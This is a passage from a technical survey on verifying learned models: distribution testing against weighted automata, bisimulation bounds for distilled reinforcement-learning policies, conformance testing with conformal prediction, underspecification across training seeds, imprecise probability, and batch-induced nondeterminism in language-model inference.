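| | | Closeness | k/log k draws, for fixed ε and η |

### Testing language models against weighted automata

A test also needs a reference model, and language has no equivalent of the Boltzmann formula. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi et al., October 2026) proposed using weighted automata. A weighted automaton has a finite set of states and assigns weights to starting in a state, to moving between states while writing a symbol, and to stopping. Multiplying the weights along each path that writes a string, then adding the products, gives the string's weight. For example, a one-state automaton might write "a" with probability 0.45, write "b" with probability 0.45 and stop with probability 0.1. Weighted automata are attractive as references because algorithms already exist for comparing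 them and checking their properties.

The first half of the proposal turns a transformer into an automaton. The theorem covers a single attention layer, whose output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the earlier tokens. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, can compute this average by keeping a running average of the vectors and a running total of the weights. The published construction mistakenly divides by the total twice, but this is easy to correct. More seriously, the weights depend on the latest token, so the calculation has to restart at each new position. Practical language models also stack many such layers.

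The method then fits an automaton to a table of the recurrent network's outputs, with a row and a column for every string up to length θ. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and θ = 2, that means 23 billion strings and about 5 × 10²⁰ table entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not applied the method to a real transformer. The fitted automaton may also have negative weights. The earlier *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an automaton ever assigns a negative value to a string. If all the weights are nonnegative, an algorithm can efficiently check whether they define a probability distribution.

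The second half tests a language model against a given automaton using plain samples. It chooses θ so that longer strings have little probability under the reference, then applies a tolerant test to the remaining k strings. The stated number of samples is on the order of √k/t² + (k/log k) log(1/δ), where t is the distance threshold. For the two-token example, that is about a billion. The formula omits the second term's dependence on t, which would raise that term by a factor of about eleven at t = 0.1, according to the rates of Canonne and colleagues.

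### Does the guarantee allow small mismatches?

As specified, the test must accept whenever the distance, measured as twice the total variation, is below t, and reject whenever it is above t. No fixed number of samples can reliably separate a distance just below t from one just above it.

The proof does not establish this guarantee. It relies on a tolerant test that accepts when the distance is below t/3 and rejects when it is above t. Suppose the model and the reference differ only on short strings, by 0.9t. The guarantee requires acceptance, but the tolerant test may give either answer between t/3 and t. The error arises because the proof subtracts the largest possible difference on long strings from the total, even when the actual difference there is smaller. The argument for rejection is similarly incomplete because it shows only that the distance on short strings exceeds t/3, while the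 tolerant test is guaranteed to reject only above t.

The formula for θ is wrong too. For the one-state automaton and t = 0.3, it gives a cutoff of one symbol, although 81 per cent of the automaton's strings are longer. The correct cutoff is 21 symbols.

The same tolerant test can give a weaker guarantee. If the tester uses a correct cutoff and treats all longer strings as one extra outcome, the test accepts distances up to t/3 and rejects those above 5t/3, which would allow for a trained network's small errors. The work required would still grow exponentially with θ, but the tester often need not rely on samples alone. An automaton with nonnegative weights can supply next-symbol probabilities, so if the language model's probabilities are also available, the method of Price and colleagues can estimate the distance from a few hundred texts.

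### Limiting the observers

Total variation distance considers every possible event, including ones that no later component would ever respond to. For continuous outputs such as sound recordings, no finite number of samples is enough for a general identity test in this distance. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, therefore limit the events to a chosen class. Each distinguisher f in the class looks at one output and returns 0 or 1. The fooling distance is the largest difference that any of them can detect:

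largest value, over all f in the class, of |average of f under p − average of f under q|

If the class contains every such function, this is the total variation distance. For a smaller class with VC dimension d, an identity test needs on the order of d/η² plain samples, however many outputs are possible. The VC dimension is the largest number of outputs that the functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible combination.

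In the factory, the later component is an alarm that sounds above some loudness limit. The class of such alarms, one for every possible limit, has VC dimension 1. About 740 generated recordings are enough to estimate, with 95 per cent confidence, the probability of sounding for all of these alarms to within 0.05. If the reference probabilities are known, the engineer can then bound the error at whatever limit the factory chooses.

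The definition that Bun and colleagues use requires acceptance only when the two distributions are identical, so a test can satisfy it and still reject a slightly inaccurate network. But the simplest version of their test estimates the difference between the distributions for every distinguisher. By moving the cutoff, a tester can accept fooling distances up to η/2 and reject those above η with a number of samples of the same order, whereas this kind of tolerance takes many more samples in total variation distance. The calculation may still be slow for a rich class of distinguishers, because the tester has to find the one with the largest difference.

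Passing such a test gives no guarantee about observers outside the class. A generator that replays 10,000 stored recordings drawn from the reference would almost certainly pass the loudness test, with a typical error of about 0.01. But its total variation distance from a continuous reference is 1, and a component that checks for repeated recordings would soon distinguish it from the reference.

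## Latent models with a measured distance to their environment

The sampler tests compare one distribution with one reference, but a world model with actions has a separate distribution for every state and action, and many environments have no formula to compare these with. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, check such a model using only recorded steps. They start with a controller that a neural network has learned by trial and error, for example to land a simulated spacecraft, and train further networks to compress the controller and its environment into a small finite model. A model-checking program such as PRISM can compute the probability of a crash in the small model. They bound the distance between the small model and the environment to carry that result over to the environment.

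### An environment and its latent copy

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a stochastic map from state and action to next state. Labels such as "crashed" mark the states that matter for safety. A policy chooses the actions. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Probabilities of events are discounted in the same way. With γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen 200 steps from now has a discounted probability of 0.13.

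The latent Markov decision process is a small copy of the environment. Its states are codes of 9 to 16 bits, which gives between 512 and 65,536 of them. An encoder network assigns a code to each real state. A new policy, distilled from the original one, chooses actions from the code alone, so it can run in both the environment and the copy. Some of the bits store each state's labels, so a crashed state never shares a code with an intact one.

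### Bisimulation distance

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, the same rewards and, for every action, the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. An experiment that records only labels and rewards cannot distinguish them. Exact bisimilarity is too strict a requirement for a learned model, where every probability is slightly off. The bisimulation distance instead measures how far two states are from being bisimilar under a fixed policy. It is 0 for bisimilar states and, in the version based on labels, 1 for states with different labels.

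Suppose two machines run every day. One breaks down with probability 0.02 a day and the other with probability 0.03. Match their futures as closely as possible. With probability 0.02 both break down, and the distance afterwards is 0. With probability 0.01 only the second does, and the distance is 1. With probability 0.97 both keep running, and the distance is d, the same as before. Discounting the next day by 0.99 gives

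d = 0.99 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.97 × d)

so d = 0.25. A difference of one percentage point a day leads to a much larger distance because it recurs every day. The distance also limits the difference in any single discounted probability. For a breakdown, these probabilities are 0.66 and 0.75.

### Two losses and a bound

Computing this distance for a continuous environment is infeasible, so Delgrange and colleagues bound it with two averages over single steps, which they call local losses. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the latent one. The transition loss L_P compares two distributions over the next code, one from taking a real step and encoding the result, and the other from taking a step in the latent model. For a finite set of codes, L_P is the average total variation distance between the two distributions.

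Both averages are over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the environment for a long time. The bound on the average gap in value follows from splitting off one step:

gap ≤ L_R + γ × K × L_P + γ × gap

K is the largest difference in value between any two codes. The first two terms are the errors made in this step, and the last is the gap that remains after it. The same average appears on both sides because one more step does not change how often the policy visits each state in the long run. Solving for the gap gives

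gap ≤ (L_R + γ × K × L_P) / (1 − γ)

For the discounted probability of an event, the bound has no reward-loss term and K is 1, so it equals γL_P/(1 − γ). This bound resembles the additive error bounds for stochastic programs, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the number of steps.

With γ = 0.99, a reward loss of 0.001 can shift values by up to 0.1, and a transition loss of 0.001 can shift the probability of an event by almost as much. If the transition loss is above about 0.01, the bound on the shift in probability exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

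The gap is also an average over all visited states, whereas a model checker usually computes a probability for the initial state. If every run lasts 200 steps, only one visited state in 200 is an initial state, so the average error there could be 200 times the bound.

### Estimating the losses from recorded steps

The reward loss is easy to estimate by averaging the differences over recorded steps. The transition loss is harder, because an exact estimate would need many next states from the same starting state and action, and a recording contains only one. Delgrange and colleagues instead average

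1 − (latent probability of the code that actually came next)

over the recording. In expectation this is never below L_P, so it is safe to use, but it can be much too high. Suppose the latent model reproduces the factory's wear rule exactly, with a 0.2 chance that an intact machine wears out in a day. The true loss is 0, but the estimate for intact machines converges to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

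Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent draws needed to estimate the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, that number is log(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. The bound on an event probability multiplies any error in the mean by 99, so estimating that bound to within 0.1 takes about 1.8 million draws. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so a recording with that many steps usually contains less information than the same number of independent draws.

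### What the experiments certify

The first version of the method trained the latent model as a variational autoencoder. Its training objective contains a KL divergence related to the transition loss, but lowering the objective does not necessarily lower that loss. Training also tended to collapse, with the encoder using only a few codes. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, the encoder used only two codes until the researchers changed how they selected training data.

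*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts both losses directly into the training objective, along with a term that matches how often the original and distilled policies visit each code. Training was up to ten times faster. The paper also changes how the model generates the next code. If a state leads to the goal half the time and to a crash the other half, for example, drawing each bit independently would wrongly give probability 0.25 to reaching the goal and crashing at once. The newer model draws each bit given the bits already drawn, like an autoregressive network.

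They tested it on five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. The fourth column below applies the bound to their measured transition losses:

| Task | Codes | Transition loss | Bound on error in an event probability | Latent failure probability | Measured value gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
| Car climbing a hill | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
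| Two-link pendulum | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Single pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

Every bound is far above 1, so none of the failure probabilities is guaranteed to hold, even approximately, in the environment. A smaller discount factor would not help much. At γ = 0.9 the bound for the lunar lander is still 1.2, even though events more than a few dozen steps ahead then hardly count. The 2021 experiments had similar transition losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper describes these losses as upper limits on the bisimulation distance, but in its theorem the upper limit is the loss multiplied by γ/(1 − γ).

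The last column compares the average return from real runs with the value computed in the latent model. For the lunar lander, the two nearly agree, which is more encouraging. But this agreement is evidence about total reward from the start of a run, and it does not bound the error in the crash probability.

Delgrange and colleagues suggest that the true transition losses are often lower than the estimates, for the reason the wear rule illustrates. But in a deterministic environment, only one next code is possible, so the estimate converges to the true loss. The standard versions of all the tasks except the lunar lander have deterministic physics, apart from random restarts, so most of the loss in those tasks probably comes from grouping many states under one code.

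Suppose a cart on a circular track moves one position per step and each code covers ten positions. A latent model that moves to the next code with probability 0.1 gives the right average speed but has a transition loss of 0.18. A second model, in which the cart never moves, has a lower loss of 0.10 because the real cart stays within its code nine times out of ten. The true discounted probability of reaching the next code is 0.95 on average, but it is 0.91 in the first model and 0 in the second. A lower transition loss therefore doesn't always mean better long-run predictions, unless it is low enough for the bound to be informative.

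### When the policy changes

The losses cover only the states and actions that the distilled policy visits, so they do not cover the original policy or any policy trained later inside the latent model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that learned mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. It later finds a shortcut that looks safe in its world model, but forklifts use the shortcut and the model was trained on almost no data from there. Suppose the measured policy takes the shortcut in one step out of 10,000, and the model is completely wrong there and exact elsewhere. The transition loss is then 0.0001 and the bound on an event probability is 0.01. If a new policy spends 5 per cent of its steps in the shortcut, the loss rises to 0.05 and the bound to 4.95, although the latent model is unchanged.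 If the old policy had never entered the shortcut, its recordings would put no limit on the new loss.

Measuring the losses again for each new policy solves the problem, but only after the robot has driven through the shortcut. An alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities everywhere. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) divides the state space into cells and estimates the probabilities of moving between them from samples, without assuming the form of the noise. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not certify a result from a given data set. The error falls as n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of state variables, so halving it takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 512 times as much with six.

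Composing several learned policies also changes which states the system visits. Delgrange describes recent work, including a 2025 paper with Guy Avni and others, that combines verified local policies into a strategy for a larger task. A robot might have one policy for each room of a building and a planner that chooses among them. Each local guarantee depends on how the robot enters the room. If the robot nearly always entered on the left of the doorway in the measured runs, but the previous room's policy usually brings it in on the right, the old average is weak evidence about the new runs. Watson and colleagues' rule for successive lighting scenarios similarly requires each scenario to end in a condition from which the next one's guarantee applies.

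Delgrange's 2026 paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. It proposes a "foundation world model", a lasting model that an agent would reuse across tasks, with a reliability estimate for each part. The agent would update these estimates as its policy changes, and the verifier would mark a shortcut as uncertified until there were enough data. The programme also includes deriving rewards from logical specifications and verifying during training instead of afterwards.

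In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a small world model as a program. A model checker would check the program against the specification, and the language model would use any counterexamples to fix it. Because this check can find plans that are unsafe in the program but not objects missing from it, such as forklifts, the agent would still have to compare the program with observations. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that errors in them could grow over repeated revisions.

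### Comparing whole trajectories

The factor of 99 arises because the bound is built up from single steps. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) avoid this factor in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* by comparing complete runs. They give two systems the same input, such as a starting position, and measure the distance between the resulting trajectories, for example as the largest gap at any moment. The systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if this distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

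Conformance lets a result about one system transfer to the other. A specification such as "the altitude always stays above 1,000" has a margin, here the lowest altitude minus 1,000. If two trajectories are never more than ε apart, their margins differ by at most ε. Suppose the two systems' trajectories stay that close with probability at least 1 − δ, and the first system has a margin of at least c with probability at least 1 − δ′. Then the second has a margin of at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The second system can fall short of c − ε only if the first system's margin is below c or the trajectories are more than ε apart, so the proof adds the probabilities of these two events.

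For example, suppose the specification requires an aircraft to stay above 1,000. If one aircraft stays above 1,300 in 95 per cent of runs, and a second stays within 200 of it in 95 per cent of runs, then the second stays above 1,100 in at least 90 per cent of runs. If the first stayed only above 1,150, the transferred margin would be −50, and we could not conclude whether the second meets the specification.

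### Conformal prediction

Qin and colleagues find ε with conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They collect K independent pairs of runs, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and set ε to the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 pairs and δ = 0.05, ε is the 95th smallest distance. A new distance is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99, so it is at most ε with probability at least 0.95.

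Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, note that K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, or 19 pairs for δ = 0.05. With fewer, the only valid limit is infinity. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more data, 18,400 draws for the local losses, but it estimates an average to within a chosen error. Conformal prediction only finds a limit that most runs stay within, and that limit may be large.

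The 95 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. Across different sets of 99 pairs, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the coverage is at least 95 per cent can use a higher position in the list. With 1,000 pairs, Lindemann and colleagues' simplest formula gives roughly the 98.9th percentile instead of the 95th.

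The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A new policy therefore requires new pairs here too.

### Conformance results on four systems

None of the case studies compares a learned world model with its environment. Each compares two controllers, or two versions of one:

- A simple model of a car had to pass through a series of regions, under two different control methods.
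- A simulated F-16 had to avoid the ground, with the original and altered controller settings.
- A car in the driving simulator CARLA had to keep to its lane in a 180-degree turn, with two learned controllers.
- A spacecraft had to approach another within a permitted cone, under the same two control methods as the simple car.

In the last three studies, between 96 and 98 per cent of new pairs were within the conformal limit, against a target of 95 per cent. For the simple car, ε was 0.78 with 50 calibration pairs and 0.71 with 3,000.

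The limits were often too wide for the transfer to be useful. The first controller for the simple car had a margin of 0.30, so the transferred margin was 0.30 − 0.71 = −0.41. The second controller's actual margin was 0.11, so it met the specification at the 95 per cent level, but the theorem could not show this. In CARLA, the lane limit was 2.25 and ε was 1.88. Runs started up to 1 unit from the lane's centre, so the first controller's margin could be at most about 1.30. This is less than ε, so the transferred margin was negative however well the controller drove.

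Qin and colleagues also prove a version for average risk. Here the risk is the average shortfall over a tail of the worst runs, and a negative value means that even those runs meet the specification on average. The second system's risk is at most the first system's risk plus the average distance over the tail of the most distant pairs:

| System | Risk of first controller | Tail distance | Bound for second controller | Measured risk of second controller |
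|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | −62.3 | 200.3 | 138.0 | −62.3 |
| CARLA | −0.31 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| Spacecraft | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

All four bounds hold, but all are positive, so none certifies the second controller. For the F-16, certification would have been correct, because the second controller was as safe as the original by this measure. In the other three cases, the second controller was less safe than the original in its worst runs.

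Qin and colleagues also seek a limit that holds for all starting states at once. They divide the simple car's starting area into 25 cells, calibrate each one separately and add an allowance for variation within a cell. However, they prove only that the limit holds with the stated probability for each starting state individually. With 25 cells, the probability that it fails somewhere could be up to 25 times the probability that it fails for a single state. Their tests also used one starting state at a time, and at least 99.96 per cent of new runs stayed within the limit.

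### An exact copy can fail

Conformance depends on how the two runs in a pair share their randomness. Suppose a system places an object uniformly at random along a 10-metre line, and a world model has exactly the same distribution but draws its random numbers independently. The two positions are within 1 metre of each other only 19 per cent of the time, so a conformance test with ε = 1 metre and δ = 0.05 would reject the model, even though its total variation distance, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance from the system are all zero.

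Qin and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a distance between distributions is the wrong measure for their purpose, because they want individual runs to stay close. This makes sense when an engineer modifies a controller and can replay the same disturbances. But nobody can replay a noisy environment's randomness inside a learned model, so much of ε may come from that randomness. An engineer can estimate that part by running the environment twice from the same starting state and measuring the distance between the two runs.

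## Networks that test alike and behave differently: the underspecification experiments

Training a network involves chance, separate from the randomness of running the model in a conformance test. The training program starts from random weights and shuffles the data, and a number called the seed determines both. Two engineers who use the same data and code but different seeds get different weights, often with nearly the same score on test data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that such networks often behave differently on other inputs. Underspecification means that many trained networks fit the training and test data equally well but differ elsewhere.

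### An epidemic that early data cannot settle

Their simplest example is not a neural network but a standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Let β be the infection rate, γ the recovery rate and s the share of people who are still susceptible. The number of infected people then grows at the rate

βs − γ

Early in an epidemic, s is close to 1, so case counts determine only the difference β − γ. The final infected share z solves z = 1 − exp(−βz/γ), so it depends on the ratio β/γ.

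| | Faster recovery | Slower recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate, per day | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate, per day | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Infected at the peak | 9% | 30% |
| Infected by the end | 68% | 94% |
| Early growth rate if the infection rate halves | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The last row matters most for a world model because it shows the effect of an action. Both models fit the early data equally well, but halving the infection rate would end the epidemic in one and only slow it in the other.

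D'Amour and colleagues fitted the two rates by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Their initial guess for the length of an infection determined which pair of rates they got, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. They had generated the data from the same model, so the difference was not caused by fitting the wrong model. Case counts begin to distinguish the two pairs only once many people have been infected. When 10 per cent of people are no longer susceptible, the growth rates are 0.15 and 0.17. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the pairs much earlier.

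### Retraining and stress tests

Nobody can write down all the neural networks that fit a data set, so the researchers sampled some by retraining:

1. Train the same network several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed.
2. Confirm that the networks have nearly equal scores on ordinary test data.
3. Run stress tests, which probe a property that the application needs, such as coping with a new camera.
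4. Check whether the scores spread out more than on the ordinary test, whether the ordinary score predicts them, and whether sampling noise could explain the spread.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a network learning a misleading cue. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and a network can learn to rely on the ink. If the ink helps predict the labels, every well-trained network should share this fault. If retrained networks instead respond differently to a feature, the training data did not determine that response.

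| Task | Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Labelling photographs, the larger BiT | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Rating how similar two sentences are, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with job statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
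| Resolving pronouns, BERT | 100 | 96.0 to 96.5% correct | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Predicting kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | Score of 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower and more widely spread after changes to test times and laboratory orders |

The ordinary score predicted stress-test results poorly. For the pronoun task, the rank correlation between the ordinary score and the gender measure was 0.08. Networks with equal scores also disagreed on many ordinary inputs. Two ResNet-50 networks typically gave different labels to 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, and to 51 per cent of photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. A component that acts on individual labels would therefore behave differently after retraining, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

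The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data (p = 0.007), but that test had only 287 images. For ten networks that classify skin conditions, sampling noise could easily explain the variation within three of the four skin types examined. For the fourth, p = 0.03, and the researchers call the skin analysis exploratory.

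Linear models can have the same problem. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor can use any one variant from such a group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that used different representatives of each group. The predictors' accuracy on British test data was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on non-British people, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

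Changing seeds yields only a small fraction of the networks a training procedure could produce, so these spreads probably understate the problem. The suggested remedy is to add requirements that the ordinary test leaves out. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney network trained without time stamps did as well on the ordinary test as the others, so they had not needed to rely on the time of day.

### Later definitions and measurements

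*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes a measure of underspecification. It is the share of the volume of all possible networks taken up by the largest collection of networks that all have low training and validation error but almost always disagree with one another on inputs from outside the training distribution. Taken literally, the definition fails for the yes-or-no tasks it addresses. At least two of any three yes-or-no answers agree, so the collection can never contain more than two different predictors.

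Teney and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the formula. They trained several networks together and penalised them for responding to the same features. Three networks trained to answer questions about photographs gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, ordinary test scores cannot identify the network that will do best on new kinds of input. They distinguish underspecification from the older idea of a Rashomon set, which contains every model with an error below some threshold and whose definition does not involve new kinds of input.

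Some stress tests need no new data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) looks for prostate-cancer models whose predicted risk rises and falls as a single measurement increases, even though clinicians expect it to move in one direction.

The effect of the random seed varies across grammatical phenomena and training setups. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models trained with three seeds on 3,264 combinations of phenomenon and setup. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but a tenth of the gaps were 0.16 or more. Larger gaps tended to occur where overall accuracy was fairly low.

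### When one medical-imaging model beats another

Seed variance also affects claims that a new method is better than an old one. Christodoulou and colleagues had estimated that in 86 per cent of papers on classifying medical images, and 53 per cent of those on outlining organs or tumours, the claimed winner had more than a 5 per cent chance of not being better. Their calculation considered only the limited number of test images. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the variance from seeds. For outlining, the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

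(s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s is the standard deviation of a method's score across images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, n is the number of test images, and δ is the standard deviation across seeds. More test images shrink the first term but not the other two.

Sanchez and colleagues set δ to 0.01, near the middle of the published range of 0.002 to 0.024. If method A leads by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error is 0.014 even with unlimited test images, and the chance that A is not better is 24 per cent. Training each method ten times and comparing the averages would reduce that chance to about 1 per cent. The published values of δ come from small studies, with 16 to 188 test images, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to be smaller on larger test sets.

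The correction applies only to claims about training methods. A hospital choosing between two finished networks will never retrain them, so seed variance is irrelevant to its choice, and more test images would be enough to decide between them.

### Three things "the network" can mean

The hospital and the researchers use the word "network" for different things. It can mean one frozen set of weights, a random draw from the training procedure, or any network that meets the acceptance criteria.

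Suppose half of all seeds produce a detector that never makes a mistake, and the other half produce one that is wrong on 20 per cent of calls. With the weights fixed, mistakes on separate calls are independent.

| Meaning of "the network" | One call fails | Two calls both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, good seed | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen weights, bad seed | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| One random draw, used for both calls | 0.1 | 0.02 |
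| Any acceptable network, used for both calls | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 |

An engineer who replaces the random draw with its average error rate of 0.1 and composes as usual gets 0.1² = 0.01, half the correct figure. That result would be right only if someone retrained the network before every call. Averaging is the same mistake as using a single table for TaxiNet, which treated the light as drawn afresh at every step.

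The error grows with the number of calls. If a factory installs the same detector on 1,000 machines and runs it once on each, it will get either no mistakes or about 200. The averaged model predicts about 100, which will practically never happen. The averaged model's predictions also don't change in light of past results. After ten calls without a mistake, the probability that the seed was good is 0.90 and the chance of a mistake on the next call is 0.02, but the averaged model still puts that chance at 0.1.

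Most guarantees in the earlier cases apply to fixed weights. The proof for the braking car, for example, covers one perception network and one image generator, and retraining either would require a new proof. Retraining a network with different random seeds provides evidence about how often training produces a network that fails. If ten retrained networks all pass a stress test, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 26 per cent of seeds produce a failure. If all of fifty pass, the limit falls to 6 per cent.

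A guarantee that covers every network meeting a set of criteria would still hold after retraining, as long as the new network also met them. But if the only criterion is a good test score, the guarantee has to cover networks that could do anything on inputs outside the test, where the probability of a mistake ranges from 0 to 1. The guarantee is useful only if the criteria limit the network's behaviour on the inputs it will receive from the rest of the world model.

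### Imprecise probability

Working with a set of networks requires a way to calculate without assigning probabilities to its members. Imprecise probability replaces a single distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set, and gives the lowest and highest probability of each event. The set is usually convex, meaning it includes all mixtures of its members. In the classic example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. The probability of red is 1/3, and the probability of green is anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

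Composing such sets is harder than composing stochastic maps. Suppose one network with an unknown false-alarm rate between 0 and 0.2 serves two factory halls. The difference between the halls' rates is then zero. If each hall has a separately trained network, the difference can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. A calculation that records only "between 0 and 0.2" for each hall cannot distinguish the two cases.

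*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows that the difficulty remains even with careful bookkeeping. It considers a program that makes one unknown yes-or-no choice and then tosses a fair coin. If the choice was yes, the program outputs red. If it was no, the program outputs green after heads and blue after tails. Green and blue are therefore always equally likely. A second program follows the same rules but makes a separate unknown choice for each side of the coin, so it could output red half the time and green the other half.

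Two ordinary rules of reasoning turn the first program into the second. One allows independent steps to change order and unused steps to be added or dropped. The other allows a step that begins both branches of an "if" to move in front of the "if". The derivation moves the unknown choice past the coin toss and into both branches, renames it in one branch, and moves both choices back out, which leaves two separate choices. If both rules hold in a system, the two programs are therefore equivalent in it. The usual calculus of convex sets distinguishes them, but violates the first rule.

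Their solution is to give every unknown choice a name. A component becomes an ordinary stochastic map with an extra input a for the unknown, and composition keeps the unknowns separate:

(g ∘ f)(z | a, b, x) = Σ_y g(z | b, y) f(y | a, x)

The three meanings of "the network" differ only in how we treat *a*. If the network has frozen weights, *a* has a fixed value. If the network is a random draw, we average over *a* at the end. If it can be any network in the acceptable set, we leave *a* open and take the lowest and highest results. Components that use the same weights receive copies of the same *a*.

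Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing named maps never gives wider bounds than composing the convex sets, and sometimes gives narrower ones. They also prove that no system could equate more programs and still keep the rules and the link to convex sets. The theory covers finite sets, so an engineer would have to reduce a network's millions of weights to a few cases, such as "low error" and "high error".

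*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the theory into a small programming language. In one example, a robot succeeds at each of two moves with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so it reaches its goal with probability between 0.36 and 0.81. The compiler rejects a program that makes the same named choice twice in a row, which could mean either reusing one outcome or drawing again with the same unknown bias. Two calls to one network are the second case, because the error rate stays the same but the errors are drawn again. A programmer can express this by choosing the unknown bias once and passing it to both calls.

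Exact bounds become slow to compute because each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of cases. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass but can treat copies as unrelated. If green earns 10 points and blue loses 10, the first coin program's expected score is exactly 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −5 to 5.

### Frozen weights with changing outputs

Even with fixed weights, a network can produce different outputs for the same input. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up thousands of numbers at every layer. If its two best candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. This can happen even at temperature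 0, where the program always picks the most probable token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the order in which the graphics chip adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. A given batch always produces the same result, but users can't control how many other requests arrive at the same time. The researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. When they used code that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

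Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often the chosen token changes between running a text alone and in a batch of 32. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 32,640 predictions:

| Number format | Changed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, 16 bits | 320 | 0.98% |
| float16, 16 bits with finer steps | 45 | 0.14% |
| float32, 32 bits | 0 | 0% |

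The disturbance depends on batch size and text length. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the chip added numbers in the same order for all three. With one version of the model, the disturbance vanished at every tested batch size for texts of 512 tokens but returned at 384 tokens for batches of 8 and 16. An engineer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system is deterministic. In the notation above, the batch size is another hidden input a. Calls made under the same load share it, so adding independent noise to each call would misrepresent the disturbance.

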